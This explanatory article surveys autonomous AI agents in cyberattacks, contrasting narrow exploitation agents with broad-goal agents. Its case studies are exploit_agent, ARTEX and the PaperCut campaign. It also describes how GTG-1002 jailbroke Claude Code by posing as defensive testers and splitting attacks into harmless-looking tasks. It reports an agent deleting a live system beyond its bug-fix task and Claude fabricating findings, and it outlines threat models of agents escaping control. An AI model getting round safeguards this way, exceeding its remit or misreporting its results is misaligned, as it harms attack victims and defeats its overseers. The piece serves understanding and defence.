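# Autonomous AI in cyberattacks: agents with broad malicious goals and narrow exploitation agents

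## Threat models and the two designs compared

An autonomous AI cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which a language model decides on and carries out some or all of the steps that a human hacker would otherwise take. Automation in this field dates back to at least the 1980s, when self-copying programs were already moving between machines. Criminals and the testers companies hire to probe their defences also use software that scans for known flaws. A language model adds the ability to read a system's responses and work out what to try next. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compares 47 systems of this kind for attack with 35 for defence.

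Two designs recur in the incidents and the forecasts. A narrow exploitation agent finds and uses security flaws. Its operator, the person or group that deploys it, sets its task and decides what to use the access for. A broad-goal agent pursues a harmful outcome, such as the shutdown of a public service, and chooses the targets and methods itself. Whether the broad-goal agent is more dangerous depends on several things that these labels don't cover.

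### The basic terms, with a water company as the example

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, their aims, abilities and resources, how they would do it, and whom they would harm. Consider a hypothetical water company that serves a mid-sized town. Customers pay bills and submit meter readings through its website, while a separate network of controllers runs the pumps. In one threat model, the attacker is a criminal gang that wants a ransom and has a few skilled members and little patience. In another, the attacker is a hostile government whose hackers can spend years gaining the ability to cut off the water in a crisis. Good backups would make the gang's plan much less effective but would do very little against the government's. A threat model that describes the attacker only as "AI" leaves out these differences, so it gives the company almost no guidance on what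 to prepare for.

Suppose the page for meter readings has a programming mistake, and a stranger who sends it the right malformed input can run commands on the web server. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. When the maker of the website software learns of the mistake, it writes a patch, a corrected version for customers to install. If an attacker exploits the flaw before the maker has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. After the patch comes out, the water company stays exposed until somebody installs it, which in many organisations takes weeks or months. A careful reader can often work out from the patch where the flaw was. So an attacker can get in without discovering anything new by being fast and persistent, and software can be both.

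An attacker who can run commands on a web server still has much to do before collecting a ransom or cutting off the water supply. An attack chain sets out the stages of an attack, from first studying the target to the final effect. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) uses the best-known version, the seven-stage Cyber Kill Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares an exploit that fits it (weaponisation), delivers the exploit (delivery) and triggers it (exploitation). Then the attacker plants software that will stay on the system (installation), opens a channel for sending it commands (command and control) and carries out the purpose of the operation (actions on objectives). The flaw in the water company's meter-reading page gets an attacker only through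 the fourth stage.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, a memory and sometimes other agents to work with. Without a scaffold, a model can only write text about the water company's website. With one that includes a web browser and a command line, it can send a request, read the error message and change the next request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and the environment it works in. Any claim about how dangerous a model is therefore includes an unstated assumption about its scaffold.

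### Four questions inside the word "autonomous"

The operator of a narrow exploitation agent might give it the address of the water company's website and tell it to find a way in and report back. The operator, not the agent, then decides whether to sell the access, demand a ransom or do nothing. The operator of a broad-goal agent might tell it only to make the company lose as much money as possible. That agent would have to judge whether the billing system, the pumps or one of the company's suppliers was the best target.

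People often describe this difference with the word "autonomous", which covers four separate questions: who sets the goal, how broad the goal is, who chooses the targets, and how long the system runs unattended. The answers can vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability. In one of their examples, an agent with only a calculator runs continuously in the background, so it has high autonomy but very little power to affect the world. Another agent has many tools but low autonomy, because it stops to ask its user for feedback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy and the goal separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5.

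Four imaginary agents show how the answers combine.

| What the agent does | Who sets the goal | How broad it is | Who chooses the targets | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into one named server and asks before each step | Operator | Narrow | Operator | Minutes |
| Looks for one kind of flaw across the internet and records every way in | Operator | Narrow | Agent | Weeks |
| Proposes ways to hurt a company and waits for approval of each one | Operator | Broad | Operator, from the agent's proposals | Minutes |
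| Works out how to hurt a company and does it | Operator | Broad | Agent | Weeks |

The second agent has a clearly narrow goal, but it could enter thousands of machines before its operator looked at the results. The third has a broad, malicious goal, but a person must approve each action just before it takes it. Even so, the third agent makes more of a choice about its targets than the second. Picking every machine that has a certain flaw is closer to filtering than to choosing, whereas picking the supplier whose failure would hurt the water company most takes some understanding of the business.

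A goal's breadth is also different from its difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure a goal's complexity by factors such as the number of subgoals and how hard they are to balance. By that measure, breaking into one well-defended server may be more complex than carrying out a vague order to cause trouble. At the top level of their scale, an agent generates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones. An operator who writes a vague instruction moves the agent toward that level, because the agent must then decide what the instruction means and so partly sets the goal itself.

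### Automation and autonomy

A system can run for a week without supervision while doing only what its maker specified in advance. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, calls this automation, as roboticists do, and gives the example of a factory robot that performs the same weld thousands of times. In his account, an autonomous system must adapt, which means perceiving its surroundings, reasoning under uncertainty and reaching its goal in situations its designers never explicitly programmed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a similar test, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) repeats. Under that test, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns.

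Mayoral-Vilches adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into a scale for security AI. At Level 0 a professional works without tools, which he considers impossible in practice. At Level 1 a person makes every decision and uses tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. At Level 2 a language model suggests plans and a person carries them out. A Level 3 system can execute a complete attack sequence in a well-defined scenario but needs a person to handle unusual cases, check its findings and fix the flaws. A Level 4 system handles the whole cycle, including the fixes, with some human oversight. A Level 5 system would handle every task in every condition with nobody involved, and he wrote that no such system existed.

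Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find flaws before attackers do. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies for rewards. Its makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its 1,060 findings before submission to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. In Mayoral-Vilches's view, a person who can veto the system at even one point is a working part of it, even if it works unattended on a single goal for hours.

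That seems right about XBOW as its makers ran it, but it is less reassuring about attackers. XBOW had human reviewers because a platform's rules required them. A criminal who can tolerate false alarms and the occasional crashed server can drop the review and run the same software with no human involved, though less accurately. This follows from Feng and colleagues' point that autonomy is a design decision. The scale also fits attackers poorly in one respect, because a tool must handle repairs to reach Level 4 and attackers have no interest in repairs. The author has a stake in the ranking, since CAI, the only named tool he puts at Level 4, is his own team's work. His product survey is from mid-2025 and has aged. *Defining AI Agents*, a review from September 2026, still reports no fully autonomous agents in operation, although it takes that statement from a 2025 source.

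Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, 39 of the 47 offensive systems operate at Level 3 and largely act without human approval, which is much more autonomy than Mayoral-Vilches's semi-automated Level 3 allows. The defensive systems are mostly at Levels 0 to 2. Part of that gap probably comes from the setting. Offensive research systems often run in sandboxes, isolated test environments where mistakes do no harm, while a defensive system that shuts down the wrong machine causes the same kind of disruption as an attacker.

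### Instrumental goals and loss of control

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose an agent is testing a water company's website and finds that one page needs a password. Getting a password becomes a goal, though nobody assigned it, and the agent may look for one in places where its operator never meant it to go. An out-of-scope action is one taken against a system that the agent had no authority to touch. Some instrumental goals, such as more access, more computing power or freedom from interruption, would help with almost any task, so even an agent with a harmless assignment may pursue them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, cite a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, with no hostile aim, had a routine bug to fix. By their account, it chose to delete and rebuild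 the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours.

Loss of control means the operator can no longer direct, correct or stop the agent. Bollinger and colleagues build two threat models for it. In the first, an agent escapes from the place where it runs and gathers resources for itself, which they think current systems cannot yet fully do. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent optimises beyond its intended limits, while people check its work less and less because it has been useful. The second requires only existing capabilities. They wrote in June 2026 that no real case of loss of control had been confirmed, so both models are untested. Neither model requires a broad or malicious goal, since an operator could lose control of an agent with a modest task and keep control of one with malicious orders.

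### Three programs that went further than their makers planned

Older malware illustrates the same point without AI. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that travels from one computer to another. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit described his goal as demonstrating how inadequate network security was. He meant the worm to use little computing time and stay out of sight. It checked whether a machine already had a copy and, if so, left it alone. But an administrator could keep the worm out by falsely reporting a copy, so Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having one.

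Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would reinfect the same machine. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. Switching a computer off killed the worm, but people typically did that only once every week or two. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimates that the worm spread to up to 6,000 computers within hours and reports no permanent damage. The whole internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), so the worm reached perhaps one in ten. *The Internet Worm Incident*, by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, describes many days of disruption, and the Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to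 more than $53,000 per site. The court upheld Morris's conviction, holding that the law required proof that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to cause the damage.

Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, was built for the very narrow purpose of sabotaging the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by interfering with their speed. It spread beyond its makers' control to several other countries, but most of those infections did little harm beyond the work of removing it, because the program was written to act only on the particular equipment at the plant.

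NotPetya had no such check. In June 2017 its makers, whom the United States and Britain identified as the Russian military, planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It made files permanently unreadable and spread by itself through company networks, from Ukrainian offices to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. One of its spreading methods worked only on computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released three months earlier. It is unclear how much the makers minded the damage outside Ukraine.

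All three programs fail the Russell and Norvig test, since everything they did came from what their makers knew beforehand. They ran for days without supervision, but their jobs were narrow. The harm depended on how they copied themselves and whether a limit on the damage held, and a narrow exploitation agent that spreads from machine to machine would raise the same two issues. As a fixed program, Morris's worm had only four ways into a computer and could no longer spread once administrators had closed them, whereas an agent might be able to look for others.

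### What an attacker needs besides an exploit

Most of the harm that people fear from either design is data theft, physical harm or economic disruption. Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that specialised AI tools could already carry out every stage of the attack chain autonomously, or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker uses the access gained to achieve the attack's goal. They call autonomous decision-making at that stage the weakest link. Agents had done well in capture-the-flag contests, which are security puzzles with a known answer, but they doubt that these contests resemble real networks, which are messier. Their evidence for the earlier stages also comes from separate demonstrations, and the tools still had to be combined into one reliable system. A narrow exploitation agent leaves the last stage to its operator, while a broad-goal agent has to carry it out alone, and what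 that involves depends on the intended harm.

Data theft requires the least of an attacker. At the water company, an attacker has to find the machine that holds the customer records, get an account with permission to read them, and copy them out without setting off an alarm. The attacker then needs a way to use the records, which might be a buyer, a company that will pay to keep them private, or an intelligence service with the staff to read them. Sorting through large amounts of stolen text used to take many people, but language models are good at it.

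Causing physical harm requires much more. The pumps are on a separate network, so the attacker needs a way to reach it. The attacker must also know what each controller does, which settings are dangerous, and how the safety devices will respond. Staff can often switch to manual operation once they notice a problem. Stuxnet worked because its makers knew the exact equipment in the plant, and an exploit for a website doesn't provide that knowledge.

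To cause economic disruption, an attack must hit many targets or a bottleneck, and its effects must last long enough for losses to mount. A water company loses very little when its billing website fails for an afternoon, and good backups can limit a serious attack to about a week of disruption. An attacker who wants money, unlike one who only wants to cause damage, must also negotiate and collect a payment without getting caught. Sometimes the victim's own precautions cause much of the disruption. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations across the southeast ran out of fuel.

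## Narrow exploitation agents in criminal use: exploit_agent and ARTEX

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026 describes a real system close to the narrow design. The software turned newly published patches into attacks on websites, while a person apparently chose which kinds of website to attack. The report is published quarterly by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers.

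### The exposed server

The exploit_agent system was on a staging server, a machine where attackers prepare operations and store their tools. Its operator had left the server open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) describes a framework of several agents that used both frontier models, the most capable language models on the market, and models running on local machines.

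exploit_agent worked from public information. It watched popular web applications, the programs behind websites, and compared their code before and after each announced patch. The models worked out which flaw the patch had fixed and drafted an exploit for it, and the system launched the exploit without anyone's approval. Security researchers call such a flaw an n-day, meaning that the software's maker has already disclosed or patched it but some computers still have it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that "vulnerability discovery", Google's term for the first step, is therefore a little generous. The software's maker had already found the flaw, and exploit_agent found it again with a strong hint from the patch. That is easier than finding a flaw nobody knows about, but it would be enough to attack the water company until the company installed the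 patch.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. The scripts could map a victim's internal network, guess passwords and install webshells, small malicious programs that give an attacker remote control of a web server. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, presumably to give the operator sole access to the victims' systems.

Victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person probably chose these targets, since patches for software used worldwide give no reason to single out France. The operator must also have decided what to do with the stolen data, but Google has not reported what that decision was.

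There is little evidence of who the operator was. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the keys for accessing the models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that the attribution rests on these comments and that the researchers did not name a group or a state. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, a Spanish news report, adds that the file's instructions were in both Russian and English. The language of a comment is weak evidence of where its writer lives or whom they work for. The word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still testing the system.

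According to NDTV, Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected, their names or the operator's name. Google also did not explicitly establish that an exploit from exploit_agent led to the theft of the data on the server. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, went a little further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called it the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate discovery, exploit writing and exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her wording could mean that the system gained access or only that it was built to. Without a count of attempts and successes, outsiders can't tell whether exploit_agent was a serious criminal business or an experiment that got into a few poorly maintained websites.

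### How much of the attack ran without a person

Otto's report described the first cyberattack that AI ran "end-to-end", with no human at any stage of the intrusion, and TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, was similar. Google's own claim, which Otto also quotes, is narrower, saying that attackers used these tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The evidence for each of the seven stages of the attack chain follows.

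| Stage | What Google reported | Did a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The system studied patches, and the operator seemed interested in French sites | Probably, in choosing the victims |
| Weaponisation | Models located the flaw and drafted an exploit | No |
| Delivery and exploitation | The system launched the exploit | No |
| Installation | Scripts on the server could plant webshells | Unknown |
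| Command and control | Webshells give an attacker remote control | Unknown |
| Actions on objectives | The server held stolen data | Unknown |

So the public evidence supports full automation for the middle of the chain. The webshell scripts are automation in Mayoral-Vilches's sense, and a person may have started each one by hand. This evidence doesn't justify the label "first fully autonomous attack", but "first unattended pipeline from patch to break-in attempt" may well be accurate.

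Even the narrower claim goes beyond what XBOW did, because XBOW's makers checked its findings before submitting them. According to Google, the operator of exploit_agent ran the corresponding steps without that check.

Whether exploit_agent was a first depends on which steps of an attack count, and Vanderlee's claim covered only what Google itself had identified. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, listed targets and their flaws, looked for exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention, but the attacker carried out the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm manually. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* includes that case among seven incidents, along with one it calls JADEPUFFER,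 in which the attacker used a flaw in an AI workflow tool for automated database extortion. Extortion comes in the last stage of an attack, so JADEPUFFER may have automated more of that stage than exploit_agent did. exploit_agent still seems new in that it wrote its own exploits from patches and then launched them.

### Free testing tools in the hands of attackers

Building a system like exploit_agent takes some skill. Other attackers have used publicly available tools that their makers present as aids to penetration testing. The best known is ARTEX, which a user called Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a "Pro" version. Microsoft has tracked attacks that use ARTEX and does not link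 ThreatBook to them.

ARTEX divides the work among several agents, according to Microsoft's description in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The operator first defines which targets the tool may attack. One model breaks the job into objectives that the software can verify. "Planner" and "worker" agents then study the target, plan an attack and carry it out, changing the plan as results come in. A reporter agent tells the operator what worked and how to reproduce it. ARTEX comes with tools for scanning networks, mapping web applications and uploading webshells, and operators can add others.

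On the four questions about autonomy, the operator of ARTEX sets the goal and the targets, while the agents choose the methods and may run unattended for hours. The design is still narrow, although the operator states the objective in plain language and nothing obvious prevents a very broad one. Breaking a job into verifiable objectives probably favours narrow goals, because software can check whether it has an administrator's password far more easily than whether it has hurt an economy.

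On 13 November the FBI warned in an alert that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in sectors including financial services, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. Fastly, which sells defences against such attacks, says in its post *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that the FBI described intrusions in which attackers gained control of an account with administrator powers in under three hours. Four days after the alert, more than 800 security chiefs, incident responders and researchers met in an emergency session. Attackers using such tools had already hit some of their organisations.

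Microsoft published its own list of users on 25 November. It names four groups that it ties to China (Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358), two that it ties to North Korea (Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet), and financially motivated users. Criminals and governments therefore use the same free tool, so identifying the tool reveals little about the threat model. Infosecurity Magazine's list of cases includes South Korean banks, customers of the IT management company ConnectWise, and an attack that took European Commission systems offline.

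Google's findings include two smaller tools, CAIRN and PentAGI. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that CAIRN's agents repeatedly observe the environment, assess what they have learned, decide on a step and take it. Google saw attackers use CAIRN against an aerospace organisation in the United States. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Google also named CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI, and found a group with links to China building its own framework, probably for espionage.

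Microsoft reports that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and Google describes these frameworks as finding and exploiting simple flaws. They do change who can carry out a whole intrusion. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that they lower the skill an attacker needs, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that ARTEX let criminals with few resources run complex attack chains.

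ARTEX is free to download, but the models that drive such tools can be expensive to run, so some attackers steal the computing capacity. In 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, dealt with several cases in which intruders ran language models on a victim's cloud account. Some victims' bills passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. The thieves resell the access at advertised prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers charge. A provider can cut off a stolen account, but not a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. exploit_agent used both provider-hosted models and models run on local hardware.

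### From patch to attack

The best-documented timings come from a campaign against PaperCut, print management software that many organisations run on their own servers. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attack traffic across the internet, starts its timeline on 27 August 2026, when PaperCut published its notice about the flaws. Within a day, according to OKDiario, security researchers had used AI to make working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker launched them against hundreds of organisations.

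This attacker used hundreds of AI agents running a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, it compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. According to GreyNoise figures reported by NDTV, the attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker collected login details from 280 victims and, from 147, also took secrets held in the operating system or the network's central directory. The number of victims fell at each step into the network, which fits the view that breaking in was easier than going further.

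GreyNoise told SC Media that most of the tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". SC Media reports that in some networks several days passed between the first entry and full administrative control because the attacker took no action. The agents could apparently have moved faster than the person directing them wanted to or managed to.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reaches a similar judgement from files the attacker left behind. Blackpoint saw no novel technique and thought that AI's strongest effect was to reduce the human effort of developing, debugging and repeating exploits. The campaign managed more than 500 target systems, and its tooling could process up to 200 at once and retry failures for as many as 100 rounds. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to use the access or hand it to others. Earlier intrusions through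 PaperCut have led to extortion. The campaign shows the narrow design on a large scale, with agents gaining access and the amount of harm depending on a decision that a person had yet to make.

Speed also produces many useless exploits. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws, and hundreds of claimed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but defenders still had to check them.

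Google's zero-day figures cover a different kind of attack, one that comes before any patch. Its analysts counted an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026. They also found that the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August.

These numbers are poor evidence about exploit_agent, which starts from patches and so adds nothing to the count. If the average of 11 covers January to August, most of the year's rise comes from August alone, since the previous seven months averaged about 9.4, only a little above 2025. AI may well have contributed to the August peak, but better detection would also raise the count, as would one busy group with a stock of flaws. A second or third month near 22 would be much stronger evidence than the peak alone.

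### Speed at the cost of stealth

Google's analysts wrote that the frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity". The agents try many things at once and retry quickly when something fails, whereas a human intruder who wants to stay hidden works slowly, tries few things and imitates an ordinary user. Google found that this unrestricted execution leaves forensic evidence in network traffic, recognisable identifiers and traces in the code. Microsoft saw the same pattern in ARTEX, which by default does nothing to hide its activity. Its bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and sudden jumps from one stage of an attack to the next stand out in logs.

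In one campaign against Microsoft 365 accounts, Storm-0940 tried common passwords across many accounts, causing more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. Forgotten passwords would not produce that pattern, but the group still went from choosing its target to privileged access in less than three hours.

That example also shows that a noisy attack helps defenders only if somebody responds to the alarm before the attacker has finished. In another case Microsoft reported, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to taking data from a company's cloud store of secrets in five minutes, which is less time than many security teams need to open an alert. Fastly also repeats a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance that the volume of activity may cause logging systems and other defensive tools to slow down or fail. Fastly sells a remedy for this, but the mechanism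 is plausible.

How much an attacker minds being noticed depends on their goal. A criminal with 500 targets can lose most of them and still make money, and Vanderlee expects that the wider reach of these campaigns "will likely compensate for any decreases in success rates". A spy usually needs to stay inside one particular network for a long time. Salt Typhoon, one of the groups on Microsoft's list, compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies, stole call records and intercepted the calls of people in government and politics. An operation like that is much less useful once the victim finds out, so it is a little surprising that the group adopted a noisy tool. It may use ARTEX early in an operation, to look for a way in, when the scan is one of the many that any large company receives.

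The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that such tools are easier to detect because they interact with almost everything they find, but that this may change once developers design frameworks for stealth. Google expects the same. Attackers can already change superficial signs such as the network address an attack comes from, so defenders have to detect attacks by their behaviour.

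### Google's judgement over the course of 2026

Google's view of AI in cyberattacks changed considerably within a year. In February Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest in building agentic AI capabilities" for making malware and tools. Most of its examples showed AI as an assistant, for instance in researching victims and writing phishing messages. At the end of April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the view of Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks were not yet common.

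By 11 May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. That spring, GTIG also identified the first zero-day it had seen an attacker develop with AI. According to Information Age, AI helped to find the flaw and generated exploit code. Vanderlee considered the November findings a significant escalation because the models had also carried out the exploitation.

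The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", included the case of a financially motivated attacker who used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. CyberInsider summarises the case. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered companies guidance on what it called a new paradigm of "machine-speed intrusions". The November report followed, along with a short announcement, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

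This change is surely real in part, since ARTEX was not public before July, but it may also partly reflect what Google happened to see. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and SC Media's account of the PaperCut campaign also relies on an exposed directory. More careful operators could have run similar systems earlier without anyone noticing. NDTV points out that Google promoted its own security products alongside the findings, which is a reason to read the slogan more sceptically than the technical account.

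The forecasts in the same report are more cautious than the slogan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months. OKDiario reports a forecast of one to three months for attacks with almost no human involvement. The two forecasts may describe different thresholds, but both imply that Google's analysts thought fully autonomous attacks were still to come on the day headlines announced the first one.

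## A spying campaign run largely by AI under human direction: GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, traced the extent of the operation and notified affected organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, is the fullest account.

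There is less public evidence about exploit_agent after the break-in. But GTG-1002 ran its agents on Anthropic's service, so the company could follow the attackers' use of Claude from the first instruction to the sorting of stolen files.

### What people decided and what the agents did

Before the campaign, the attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude (sub-agents) and collected the results. The sub-agents used common security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work. To get around this, the attackers posed as staff of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless by themselves.

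Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the organisations and entered them into the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Breaking in | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, then used them | Approved the move from study to attack |
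| 4. Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the login details and approved their use |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the systems, accounts and data found | Could use the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

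The agents needed a person's approval before they attacked, before they used stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and before the final removal of data. Choosing the target was a fourth human decision, which fits the estimate of perhaps four to six per campaign in Anthropic's shorter post of the same title. If a campaign means the work against one target, 30 targets would have taken at most 180 decisions, and probably far fewer, because most attempts failed.

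The human operator spent little time on each decision. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

Some approvals also came later than the table suggests. In the break-in example, the agents had already tested the exploit, apparently against the target, when the operator approved its use. In the database example, they created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved what to take. Anthropic doesn't explain whose system that was, but if it belonged to the attackers, the data had already been stolen when the operator gave approval.

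The operator used these approvals for quality control. They did little to protect the victims, since the person giving them wanted the attack to succeed, but they did limit its pace. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude did not move from scanning to the next step until a person had reviewed the results. He added that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off. So the system could have run all night, but it seems to have been idle for much of the time because its operators were off work.

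### What the attackers got

The roughly 30 targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions", and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four. CyberScoop described at least 30 organisations as breached, which confuses attempts with successes. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

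The victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The agents took user login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and at one technology company they searched databases for proprietary information. Anthropic did not name the victims and said only that the amount of data was large, so outsiders can't estimate the harm. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the accounts would not have ended that access. The victims had to find and close it themselves, so notifying them was at least as important as banning the accounts.

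Attackers without state backing can also steal data this way. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) relays findings by the security company Gambit Security that one attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records from nine Mexican government organisations. According to Gambit, the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 to run commands, develop exploits and analyse the data.

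### A broad aim that stayed with the operator

GTG-1002 falls between a narrow exploitation agent and an agent with a broad malicious goal. Its goal, gathering intelligence, was broad, since nobody can specify in advance which files in a chemical company's network will be worth having. But the human operators kept control of that goal and chose which organisations to attack. The agents chose targets only inside each network, for example by picking out the most valuable databases, and ran unattended for a few hours at a time. A narrow exploitation agent would have reported back once it had access, while a broad-goal agent would have picked the 30 organisations itself and decided when it had collected enough.

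The operators hid the wider malicious purpose from the agents, and the attack relied on this because Claude would probably have refused a plain order to spy on a government. A broad-goal agent has to be given the harmful aim in some form before it can plan toward it. Splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces gets around a commercial model's safeguards, but it leaves the overall plan to people and the code they wrote. An attacker with a capable model that has no safeguards wouldn't need to split the attack this way.

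The separation was probably incomplete. The agents sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which is hard to do without some idea of who wants the data and why. But a legitimate tester might also rank files by sensitivity to show a client what is at risk, so even this task may have passed as defensive work.

### Results the agents made up

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

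Such errors do an attacker the least harm where software can check the result, as with ARTEX's objectives. A false password fails as soon as anyone tries it, but no quick test shows whether a document is a trade secret or an old press release. A spy agency that acts on an invented secret may be worse off than if it had stolen nothing. Fabrication is therefore a much more serious problem for an agent that has to judge for itself whether it is achieving a broad goal than for a narrow exploitation agent.

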